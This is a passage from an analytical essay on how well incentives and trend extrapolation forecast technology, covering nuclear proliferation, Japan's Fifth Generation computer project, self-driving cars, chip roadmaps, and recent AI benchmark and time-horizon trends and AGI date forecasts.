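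Yusuf finds that early forecasters often mistook the ability to build a nuclear bomb for the intention to build one. The British politician Denis Healey wrote in 1960 that no country with the ability had yet resisted the temptation. But the British writers Leonard Beaton and John Maddox reckoned that Canada had been able to build a bomb since 1957, and it had chosen not to. McNamara did better when he considered motives. He judged that, among countries without the bomb, China, Israel and Egypt had the strongest motives to build one, and China and Israel later did.

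Even good information about motives may not be enough to predict behaviour. In a stag hunt, racing and holding back are both equilibria, so the payoffs alone don't determine which will occur. In 1977, Lewis Dunn and William Overholt described chains along which the bomb might spread as each country responded to its neighbours. One began with India and Pakistan, and another with Argentina and Brazil. India and Pakistan both tested weapons in 1998. Argentina and Brazil agreed in 1991 to inspect each other's nuclear plants, and neither built a bomb. The two pairs differed in other ways. For example, India and Pakistan had fought several wars. But someone who knew only that each country would fear a neighbour's bomb could not have predicted which pair would arm.

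### Why Germany and Japan did not arm

As the Cold War ended, several realist scholars, who explain what states do mainly by the distribution of power among them, expected more countries to arm. Mearsheimer (1990) predicted in *Why We Will Soon Miss The Cold War* that Germany would eventually turn to nuclear weapons because it would not trust the Soviet Union to refrain from nuclear blackmail forever. He thought the further spread of nuclear weapons was Europe's most probable future. Kenneth Waltz named Germany or a West European state, Japan and China as possible new great powers in *The Emerging Structure of International Politics* (Waltz, 2008), first published in 1993. In 2000, he added in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* that Japan faced growing pressure to acquire nuclear weapons and that its inhibitions would fade with the memory of the Second World War.

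Germany and Japan still have no nuclear weapons. Mearsheimer had assumed that American forces would leave Western Europe and take their nuclear weapons with them, but this doesn't excuse his error, because he also predicted that they would probably leave once the Soviet threat had gone. The month after his article appeared, Germany renounced nuclear weapons again in the treaty that settled its reunification. Some of his other forecasts were good, including his warnings that Yugoslavia might fall into civil war and that Europe would become more violent than it had been since 1945. By his count, wars in Europe had killed about 15,000 people between 1945 and 1990. The Yugoslav wars alone killed more than 100,000.

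A defender of these forecasts can reply that American protection was itself an incentive. A country has less to gain from its own bomb if a superpower has promised to defend it, and more to lose if that superpower threatens to punish it for building one. This is a good explanation, and some officials used it before the outcome was known. An American intelligence estimate of 1960 judged that European countries would resist building their own bombs as long as American guarantees remained credible. Rostow (1964), in *A Way of Thinking About Nuclear Proliferation*, urged the American government to study what affected the decision in each capital and "operate directly upon" it. The explanation also fits Waltz's list, because China, the only candidate without American protection, is the one that clearly became a great power.

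Britain and France are exceptions to this explanation, since they built their own bombs despite being America's allies. Doubt that America would risk its own cities to save Paris might explain France's choice, but West Germans had similar doubts about Bonn, and their country held back. If the guarantee is used to explain Germany's restraint and doubt about the guarantee is used to explain France's bomb, the account can fit either choice after the fact, so it can't be used to forecast which one a country will make.

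The account can produce a forecast if someone fixes the payoffs in advance. Suppose Germany is 80% likely to build a bomb without American protection and 10% likely with it. Someone who thinks the protection is as likely to end as to last should put the chance of a German bomb at 45%. Someone who is 90% sure it will last should put it at 17%. The two forecasters agree about Germany's incentives but disagree about what the United States will do, which they can't infer from those incentives.

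Waltz tried to defend the theory by saying that realists wrongly predicted NATO's end because they underestimated "America's folly", and by accepting that realist theory predicts what will happen better than when. A realist can therefore still say that Germany and Japan have not acquired nuclear weapons yet. SIPRI reports that Germany is discussing nuclear cooperation with France. *Japan nuclear debate unnerves proponents of pacifism* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi has refused to say whether Japan will keep its pledge not to possess or produce nuclear weapons or allow them into the country. Although Japan is still far from building a bomb, she has since said that the wording of the clause against allowing them in is open to discussion, according to Global Times' *Takaichi's claim on nuclear policy wording*.

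If Japan builds a nuclear weapon in 2035, Waltz will have been right about the pressure on it to do so. But a neighbour that began preparing for a Japanese bomb in 1993 would have waited 42 years for it. Similarly, a prediction that competition will eventually produce AGI may be correct without helping anyone decide what to do this decade.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Strong incentives can also lead to a lot of effort and disappointing results. In 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry announced a ten-year project to build a "fifth generation" of computers that would hold conversations, translate languages, interpret pictures and reason. The ministry reportedly planned to spend about $850 million. A new institute in Tokyo, staffed by researchers on loan from the big electronics companies, began work in 1982.

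The institute bet on logic programming, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. It planned to run such programs on special machines with many processors working at once.

Other countries took the threat seriously. In 1983 *The Fifth Generation*, by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, warned Americans that they could lose the computer industry to Japan. That year DARPA began Strategic Computing, a programme to develop machines that think, and spent about $1 billion on it over a decade. The programme aimed to produce a vehicle that could drive itself, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help manage naval battles. American companies had already formed a research consortium, MCC, and Congress relaxed antitrust law in 1984 to reduce the legal risk of such cooperation. Britain started the Alvey programme, with £200 million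 from the government and about £150 million from industry.

A forecaster reasoning from incentives could have predicted this reaction quite well, because the prize looked large and a rival seemed to be pursuing it. Governments funded a response within two years.

The technical results were much harder to predict. By 1992 the Japanese institute had spent about $400 million. It had trained many researchers and built machines that ran logic programs on hundreds of processors, but the machines could not converse or reason as the ministry had hoped. Ordinary computers had become so much faster and cheaper that few customers wanted specialized ones. The New York Times reported in June 1992 that the ministry was offering the project's software free to anyone, including foreigners.

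The American and British programmes did somewhat better, mainly because they spread their money over many kinds of research. DARPA's vehicle could follow roads slowly, but the agency gave up the larger goal. The Alvey programme got British companies and universities to work together, though it did little to make British computer makers more competitive.

The ministry was eventually right that computers would converse and translate, which supports forecasting direction from incentives. But a Japanese official who had correctly foreseen the value of such machines would still have been wrong about the date, the method and the winner, because the machines came decades later, mostly from American companies, and used neural networks trained on huge amounts of text.

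### Self-driving cars

Companies had even clearer reasons to develop self-driving cars. A taxi company that no longer paid drivers could charge much less, and a car that drove better than people could save many lives. Investors had put about $100 billion into the technology by 2022. Several of the people spending the money also predicted when the cars would be ready.

| Who made the promise | What they promised | What happened |
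|---|---|---|
| **Sergey Brin of Google, 2012** | Ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years | Waymo, which began as Google's project, opened a driverless service to the public near Phoenix in 2020 |
| **Ford, 2016** | Driverless cars in commercial service, in large numbers, in 2021 | Argo AI, the developer Ford backed, closed in 2022 |
| **John Zimmer of Lyft, 2016** | Most Lyft rides in self-driving cars within five years | Lyft sold its self-driving unit in 2021 |
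| **General Motors, 2017** | A driverless taxi service in big cities in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise began charging for driverless rides in 2022, and GM stopped funding the service in 2024 |
| **Elon Musk of Tesla, 2019** | More than a million robotaxis in 2020 | Tesla opened a small service in Austin in 2025, with an employee in each car |

These companies knew their incentives but misjudged how hard it would be to deal with rare events, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light. A car that handles 99% of situations can give an impressive demonstration and still be years away from working without a driver.

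Proving that a self-driving car is safe takes time too. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated in 2016 that self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they killed no more people per mile than American drivers did. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take more than twelve years to cover that distance.

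Even a self-driving car that works may not be widely used. In October 2023 a Cruise car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, then dragged her along the road. California suspended Cruise's permit within weeks, and the company never recovered. A robotaxi company also has to buy cars, build depots and get permission to operate in each new place.

By 2026 the pessimists had also been proved wrong. In October 2022 Bloomberg Businessweek published *Even After $100 Billion, Self-Driving Cars Are Going Nowhere*. In February 2026 Waymo said it was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas, and Baidu was running a large service in China. These services are a success, but they are still small compared with Uber, which handles more than 200 million trips and deliveries a week. Incentives kept some companies working through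 a decade of disappointment, as the argument predicts, but most of the companies in the table gave up.

### Why more effort does not fix a date

Effort can also produce results sooner than expected. Yusuf notes that five days before the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, American intelligence still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date.

Dates are uncertain even when a forecaster knows exactly how hard everyone is trying. In the earlier example of two firms racing for an invention, the first success takes two and a half years on average if both work fast. But there is a one-in-ten chance that it comes within about three months and the same chance that it takes more than five years and nine months.

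In practice nobody knows the hazard rate, because nobody knows how much work remains. Suppose an invention needs between 10 and 1,000 units of work and the industry does 10 units a year. The invention will take between one and 100 years. If a larger prize leads the industry to double its effort, the range becomes six months to 50 years. The invention will arrive sooner, but the latest date is still 100 times as far away as the earliest.

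More effort can narrow the range if it teaches people how hard the problem is. This happened with estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb. It happened much more slowly with self-driving cars, because every improvement revealed new situations that the cars couldn't handle.

### What incentives forecast well

Incentives are a better guide to the direction of a change. If a prize grows and nothing else changes, people will usually work harder for it, and more of them will try. In 1969 American intelligence predicted that the Soviet Union would seek "rough parity" with the United States in nuclear forces, which it did. Forecasters also correctly expected that no other nuclear power would match the two superpowers during the Cold War, since none could afford to.

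They did much worse when they tried to predict amounts. A 1957 estimate allowed for up to 500 Soviet intercontinental missiles by mid-1961, when there were four. Even after the Soviet build-up was well under way, American intelligence projected that the Soviet Union would have modernised 93% of its long-range nuclear forces by 1985, but the actual figure was 56%. In 1977 Michael Mandelbaum suggested that China might have a force as large as the superpowers' by 2000. SIPRI estimates that China has about 620 warheads in 2026, and that even 1,000 would be about a quarter of the current American or Russian stockpile. China's arsenal is growing faster than any other country's, so Mandelbaum was right about the direction, but his date was too early by at least a generation.

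Spending is easier to forecast than results because it depends mostly on decisions people have already made. A company that has ordered chips, signed an electricity contract and started on a data centre will probably spend more next year. Its rivals also have a fairly clear incentive to match it. Growth in AI spending is therefore one of the safer predictions to draw from incentives, at least for a year or two.

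Spending can still stop suddenly when investors lose confidence in the results, as General Motors' spending on Cruise did. A ten-year forecast of spending therefore depends partly on technical progress, which is itself uncertain.

### Forecasts that help to make themselves true

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year for the next decade. In 1975 he changed the doubling period to two years. The prediction, known as Moore's law, roughly held for decades, partly because the industry used it as a plan.

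A new generation of chips needs new machines, materials and designs from many companies at the same time. A company that develops its part early earns nothing from it until the others are ready. If a chip depends on ten suppliers and each has an 80% chance of being on time, there is only an 11% chance that all ten will be. If each has a 98% chance, the figure rises to 82%. Suppliers with a shared timetable have more reason to finish on time, because each expects the others to do the same.

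American chip companies drew up a joint roadmap in 1992, and companies from Europe and Asia joined the effort later in the decade. The roadmap set out what chips would require in each future year and marked the requirements that nobody yet knew how to meet. The forecast helped researchers decide where to work, partly because people believed it.

The industry's roadmap only worked where a solution existed. The 2001 edition projected clock speeds above 11 gigahertz by 2010, but faster chips produced too much heat, and ordinary desktop processors that year ran at less than 4 gigahertz. Every company had the same target and a strong incentive to reach it, but none did. The industry ended the roadmap in 2016, when only a few companies could still afford to make the most advanced chips.

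Forecasts about AI may work in a similar way. Talk of a race can lead rivals to start one. If electricity companies and chip makers believe that developers will need ten times as much computing power, they will build more capacity that developers can then use. Belief in a forecast of computing power or spending can therefore help make it come true, but it has less effect on whether a model trained with that computing power can do a scientist's job.

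### Warnings that help to make themselves false

A warning can help prevent what it predicts. Kennedy said his fear would come true "unless we are successful" in the test-ban talks. That August, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban all nuclear tests except those underground. The Committee on Nuclear Proliferation argued in its January 1965 report to President Johnson that a major American effort could stop or slow the spread of nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968. Sweden, which was on McNamara's list and had done serious work towards a bomb, signed it that year.

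It is therefore unfair to count Kennedy's warning as a simple failure, though we also can't assume that people heeded every warning that didn't come true. A better test is whether the warning led to action that changed the decisions of the countries concerned. The treaty probably helped in Sweden, but so did the cost of a bomb and a strong domestic campaign against it. Kennedy's condition is also hard to apply, because he got only part of the test ban he wanted. The partial ban still allowed underground tests, and India's first test, in 1974, was underground.

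The Committee on Nuclear Proliferation thought other countries were unlikely to abstain from nuclear weapons indefinitely if the superpowers continued their arms race. The superpowers continued it for another two decades, and most of the countries on the lists still abstained.

A forecast can also influence which policies people consider. In *Oracles of Proliferation*, Pelopidas (2011) argues that a shared view of nuclear history, which he calls the "proliferation paradigm", discouraged new ideas among American experts and officials. They tended to discuss how quickly and forcefully to apply existing policies and seldom considered alternatives. People who regard the course of AI as settled could make the same mistake by debating how fast to adapt to it without asking whether they could change it.

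## How forecasts of AI progress have fared

AI is a good test of how well people can predict a technology's progress, because researchers have measured it for years and many forecasters have published predictions with numbers and dates. Extending past trends has worked fairly well for a year or so at a time. But few forecasters predicted when progress would speed up, and nobody could have worked out its rate from developers' incentives.

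### Extending a line

Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, asked how wrong such extrapolations usually are. They studied 53 technologies, such as solar panels, whose costs had tended to fall by a steady percentage each year. Their model treats the logarithm of the cost as a random walk with drift, which means it changes every year by a constant amount (the drift) plus a random shock. In this model the effect of a shock is permanent, so the best forecast starts from the latest cost, even if that cost is off the older trend line.

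Such a forecast can go wrong because shocks accumulate, and also because the forecaster has to estimate the drift from a limited number of past years. If *K* is the typical size of a year's shock and the forecaster has *m* years of data, the expected squared error *τ* years ahead is

*K*²(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*).

The first term comes from the shocks and the second from the estimated drift. The table gives the typical error, the square root of the whole expression, in multiples of *K*.

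| Years of data | 1 year ahead | 5 years ahead | 10 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 1.2 | 4.2 | 7.7 |
| **5** | 1.1 | 3.2 | 5.5 |
| **20** | 1.0 | 2.5 | 3.9 |

If a typical yearly shock moves the cost by 10%, a ten-year forecast will typically be off by a factor of about 1.5 when based on 20 years of data, and about 2.2 when based on two. Future shocks and uncertainty about the trend contribute equally to the error when the forecast covers as many years as the data. For longer forecasts, most of the error comes from not knowing the trend. Farmer and Lafond's full model also lets one year's shock carry over into the next, which makes the errors larger. They tested it by making forecasts from past dates and comparing them with later costs, and the errors grew much as the model predicted.

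A forecaster can use this method without knowing why costs fall. Moore's law, in its general form, relates cost to time, while Wright's law relates it to the total number of units ever made. *Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes research that found Wright's law slightly more accurate. Wright's law gives effort a role, because companies learn by producing. But when total production grows at a steady rate, both laws predict the same cost trend, and nobody can tell from the trend whether time or effort lowered the cost. The same difficulty arises with AI, because developers have steadily increased the computing power they use.

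Scaling laws are formulas that relate an AI model's size, data and computing power to its training error, or how badly it predicts the next piece of text. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2020 that ten times the computing power reduced this error by about 11%. OpenAI later predicted GPT-4's error accurately from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. Abilities are harder to predict, partly because small improvements compound over a long task. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time will finish a hundred-step task 13% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99.5% of the time will finish it 61% of the time.

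### When the slope changed

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into a capability index. People can use it to compare models from different periods, even after newer models reach the top score on older tests. On its scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.

Epoch AI finds that the best score rose by about 6 points a year before the first reasoning model appeared in September 2024, and has risen by 14 points a year since. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering. In *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI instead dates the change to April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15, but warns that the earliest data are very uncertain. By both estimates, the pace of progress roughly doubled during 2024.

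Extending the slower line to mid-November 2026 gives an expected best score of about 146. Claude Fable 5.2, released that month, scored 173.4, as Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. Even at the faster rate, a 27-point gain would take nearly two years.

The faster line did much better. Epoch fitted it to record-setting models up to June 2026 and projected a score of 168 for 12 November, with a 90% prediction interval from 164.5 to 174.1. Fable 5.2 scored just inside the upper end of the interval, about four and a half months ahead of the line. That is a respectable result for a forecast five months ahead, although the interval covered eight months of progress.

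Epoch's line reaches 170 on 1 January 2027, which is below the record of 173.4 that Fable 5.2 has already set. Farmer and Lafond's random walk model would start from that record and reach about 175 by the same date.

### Three doubling times from one series

METR measures AI progress by time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human would take. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the doubling time at 89 days for the trend since 2024 and 131 days for the trend since 2023. METR's original estimate, for the trend since 2019, was about seven months. The table starts from 12 hours and uses 207 days as the doubling time for the 2019 trend.

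| Doubling time | Horizon after one year | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|
| **89 days** | 206 hours | 3,530 hours |
| **131 days** | 83 hours | 570 hours |
| **207 days** | 41 hours | 138 hours |

The longest projected horizon is five times the shortest after one year and 26 times the shortest after two. By February 2028, a model could be doing tasks that would take a person three and a half weeks of full-time work, or tasks that would take more than a year and a half.

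The choice between these trends depends on whether the speed-up of 2024 will last. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on an online forum, argues that it won't. Developers achieved much of it through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. Reinforcement learning used little computing power at first, so developers could increase that amount much faster than their total computing power. If it uses 1% of the total, they can give it ten times as much without adding to the total, but once it uses half, the amount can hardly grow faster than the total. The post therefore predicted slower growth in 2026 or 2027. This is a good reason not to rely on the 89-day trend for long, though developers may find another method to scale up.

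It is hard to check which trend was right. METR estimates a model's horizon by fitting a curve to its successes and failures and finding the task length at which it would succeed half the time. If the model succeeds at almost everything, that length is beyond the longest tasks, and a few failures can change the estimate a lot. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report*, the tasks behind the original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with the organisation's existing tasks. Even the slowest trend in the table passes 16 hours within three months.

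METR published new results in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), the update includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse when a task requires judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

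Doubling an AI's time horizon may be harder at some lengths than at others, even when the horizon is measured well. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. He found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them two minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models made most of the easier gain between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, so some of the rapid doubling in those years came from the choice of tasks, and the later doublings were probably harder.

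Results on real work are less impressive. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's data on how its staff use AI. The length of task that AI could complete with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. The data cover only four months, and OpenAI paused some of its work during that time. Still, a trend measured on tasks that a computer can mark may not apply to other work, so it may be a poor guide to how AI will affect research or employment.

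### Experts who expected too little, and a scenario that expected too much

In August 2021, professional forecasters commissioned by Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, predicted that the best model would score 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, by June 2022. The actual score was 50.3%.

The Forecasting Research Institute held a larger tournament in 2022, with 169 participants. Some were experts in the subjects and others were superforecasters, people who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting contests. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Both groups underestimated progress on MATH and two other AI benchmarks, according to *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of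 AI Research*. The experts typically expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the superforecasters in 2035, but AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

Scores on harder tests have since risen even faster. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, scored 32% on the most difficult tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, according to Epoch AI's page on the model. Six months later, Claude Fable 5 scored 88%, as The Decoder reported in *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, and the best score is now 100%.

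Whether AI has passed a test can depend on the testing software. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules a model has to work out for itself. When the test came out in March 2026, no leading model scored above 1%. Buntz (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September with the standard software and 99.9% with software adapted to OpenAI's models. A forecast that a model would reach 80% by September would have been right only with the adapted software.

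The best-known detailed forecast predicted faster progress than occurred in 2025. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI takes over all coding and then advances to superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the group concluded that actual progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the scenario's, based on its preferred method of averaging over categories of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions gave 75%, and the median was 84%.

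One of the scenario's largest errors was its forecast for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems. The group predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025, but the best models reached about 75%. OpenAI later audited 138 of the problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59% of those had tests that rejected correct solutions. These flawed problems make up about 16% of the whole set, so a model that solved every problem correctly might have scored only 84%.

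If progress continued at 65% of the scenario's speed, the advance from automated coding to superintelligence would take place between late 2027 and mid-2029. The group expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, so it moved this range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The group deserves credit for publishing predictions exact enough to grade. But a year of slower progress than in the scenario is weak evidence for or against its central claim, that AI will greatly speed up its own development.

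The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, grades its own predictions. Of the 69 it made between 2018 and 2025, it counts 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. A 48% success rate might be excellent for surprising predictions but poor for safe ones, and the count doesn't separate the two.

### Dates for AGI

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive have moved both earlier and later. A forum post, *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard*, says that experts' median dates moved from roughly 2060 to roughly 2033 in six years. But some forecasts have moved later since 2023. On Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, the median date for "weakly general AI" moved from around 2026 in 2023 to August 2028 in July 2026, so forecasters expected it in about two years, compared with about three years in 2023.

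The wording of the Metaculus question may explain part of the delay. A single system has to pass several tests, including a conversation test like the one used for the Loebner Prize, a contest last held in 2019, so a sufficiently capable system could exist for some time before anyone ran them all. The site's question about a more demanding "first general AI system" had a median forecast of October 2032.

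The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, surveyed in April and May 2026, gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100. Its superforecasters gave 2047. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that both groups had raised their expectations of AI's effects over the previous nine months. The question set a high standard for AGI, requiring AI to be better than most top professionals at every mainly non-physical occupation. The gap between 2032 and 2050 therefore reflects different definitions as well as different views about progress.

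Panel forecasts can also be misread. An earlier survey asked members what share of the panel would eventually judge that progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. The institute first reported the answers as the probabilities of those outcomes, and corrected this after readers objected in the comments on *Introducing LEAP*. Someone who expects 30% of the panel to choose "rapid" may still be almost certain that most of it will choose something else.

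### What the trends depend on

Epoch estimated in 2024 that the computing power used for the largest training runs had grown by four to five times a year since 2010. Better methods also let developers do more with the same computing power, which Ho and colleagues estimated was equivalent to multiplying it by another 2.8 each year. Together, these made effective computing power grow about thirteenfold a year. If developers stopped increasing their spending and chips gave about 30% more computing power per dollar each year, effective computing power would grow 3.7-fold a year, which is half the pace on the logarithmic scale used in scaling laws. If the capability index followed effective computing power, it would rise by about 7 points a year instead of 14.

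This calculation is rough, and it may understate the slowdown, because researchers also need money and computing power to find better methods. But it shows that the trend depends on budgets continuing to grow, which rivalry encourages. Developers also need enough electricity and advanced chips, and either could run short even if investors stayed enthusiastic.

AI could speed up its own progress by helping with research. Newsroom America mentions a heavily redacted METR study which found that AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic. If that is right and the effect keeps growing, forecasts that extend the trend from past years will be too low.

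Deliberate pauses could slow the trend, but the ones in 2026 were too short to show up in the index. At 14 points a year, an 11-day pause leaves the index 0.4 points below trend, and a six-week delay leaves it 1.6 points below. The lower end of Epoch's interval for November was 3.5 points below its trend line, so progress would have had to stop for about three months before the result looked unusual.

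### Whether rivalry sets the pace

AI progress sped up in 2024 following a new method, which OpenAI used in the first reasoning models it released that September. OpenAI's incentives to improve its models had not grown sharply that month, so technical opportunity better explains the timing. Competition helps explain why other companies copied the method so quickly. In January 2025, DeepSeek released a reasoning model that scored only three points below o1, the best model OpenAI had released by then.

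GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for about a year from March 2023, when progress was slow. The next longest lead in Epoch AI's analysis lasted little more than three months. Close competition could explain both the shorter leads and the faster progress, by making developers hurry. But a powerful new method that is easy to copy would have the same effects, even if nobody was trying harder.

Better evidence would come from a change in rivalry that had nothing to do with technology, such as a lawsuit or a failed investment that forced a leading developer to close. If the others then cut their training budgets or took longer over each model, although they had the same staff, chips and ideas as before, rivalry must have been making them hurry. If they continued at the same speed, the technical opportunity and the wish for earlier income would better explain their pace. A researcher would have to check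 that the survivors hadn't hired the closed company's staff.

Researchers could also draw on Cockburn and Henderson's study of drug companies to test whether a developer raises its training budget after a rival's success, controlling for published discoveries available to both. They would need the companies' confidential records, including the dates of training decisions. Public release dates are a poor substitute, because a company can respond to a rival within days by releasing a model it finished months earlier.

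An enforced limit on the speed of development would also provide evidence about why developers hurry. Those that had hurried only because they feared one another would have little reason to complain about a limit that bound all of them, while those that wanted the technology or the income sooner would probably lobby to raise it.
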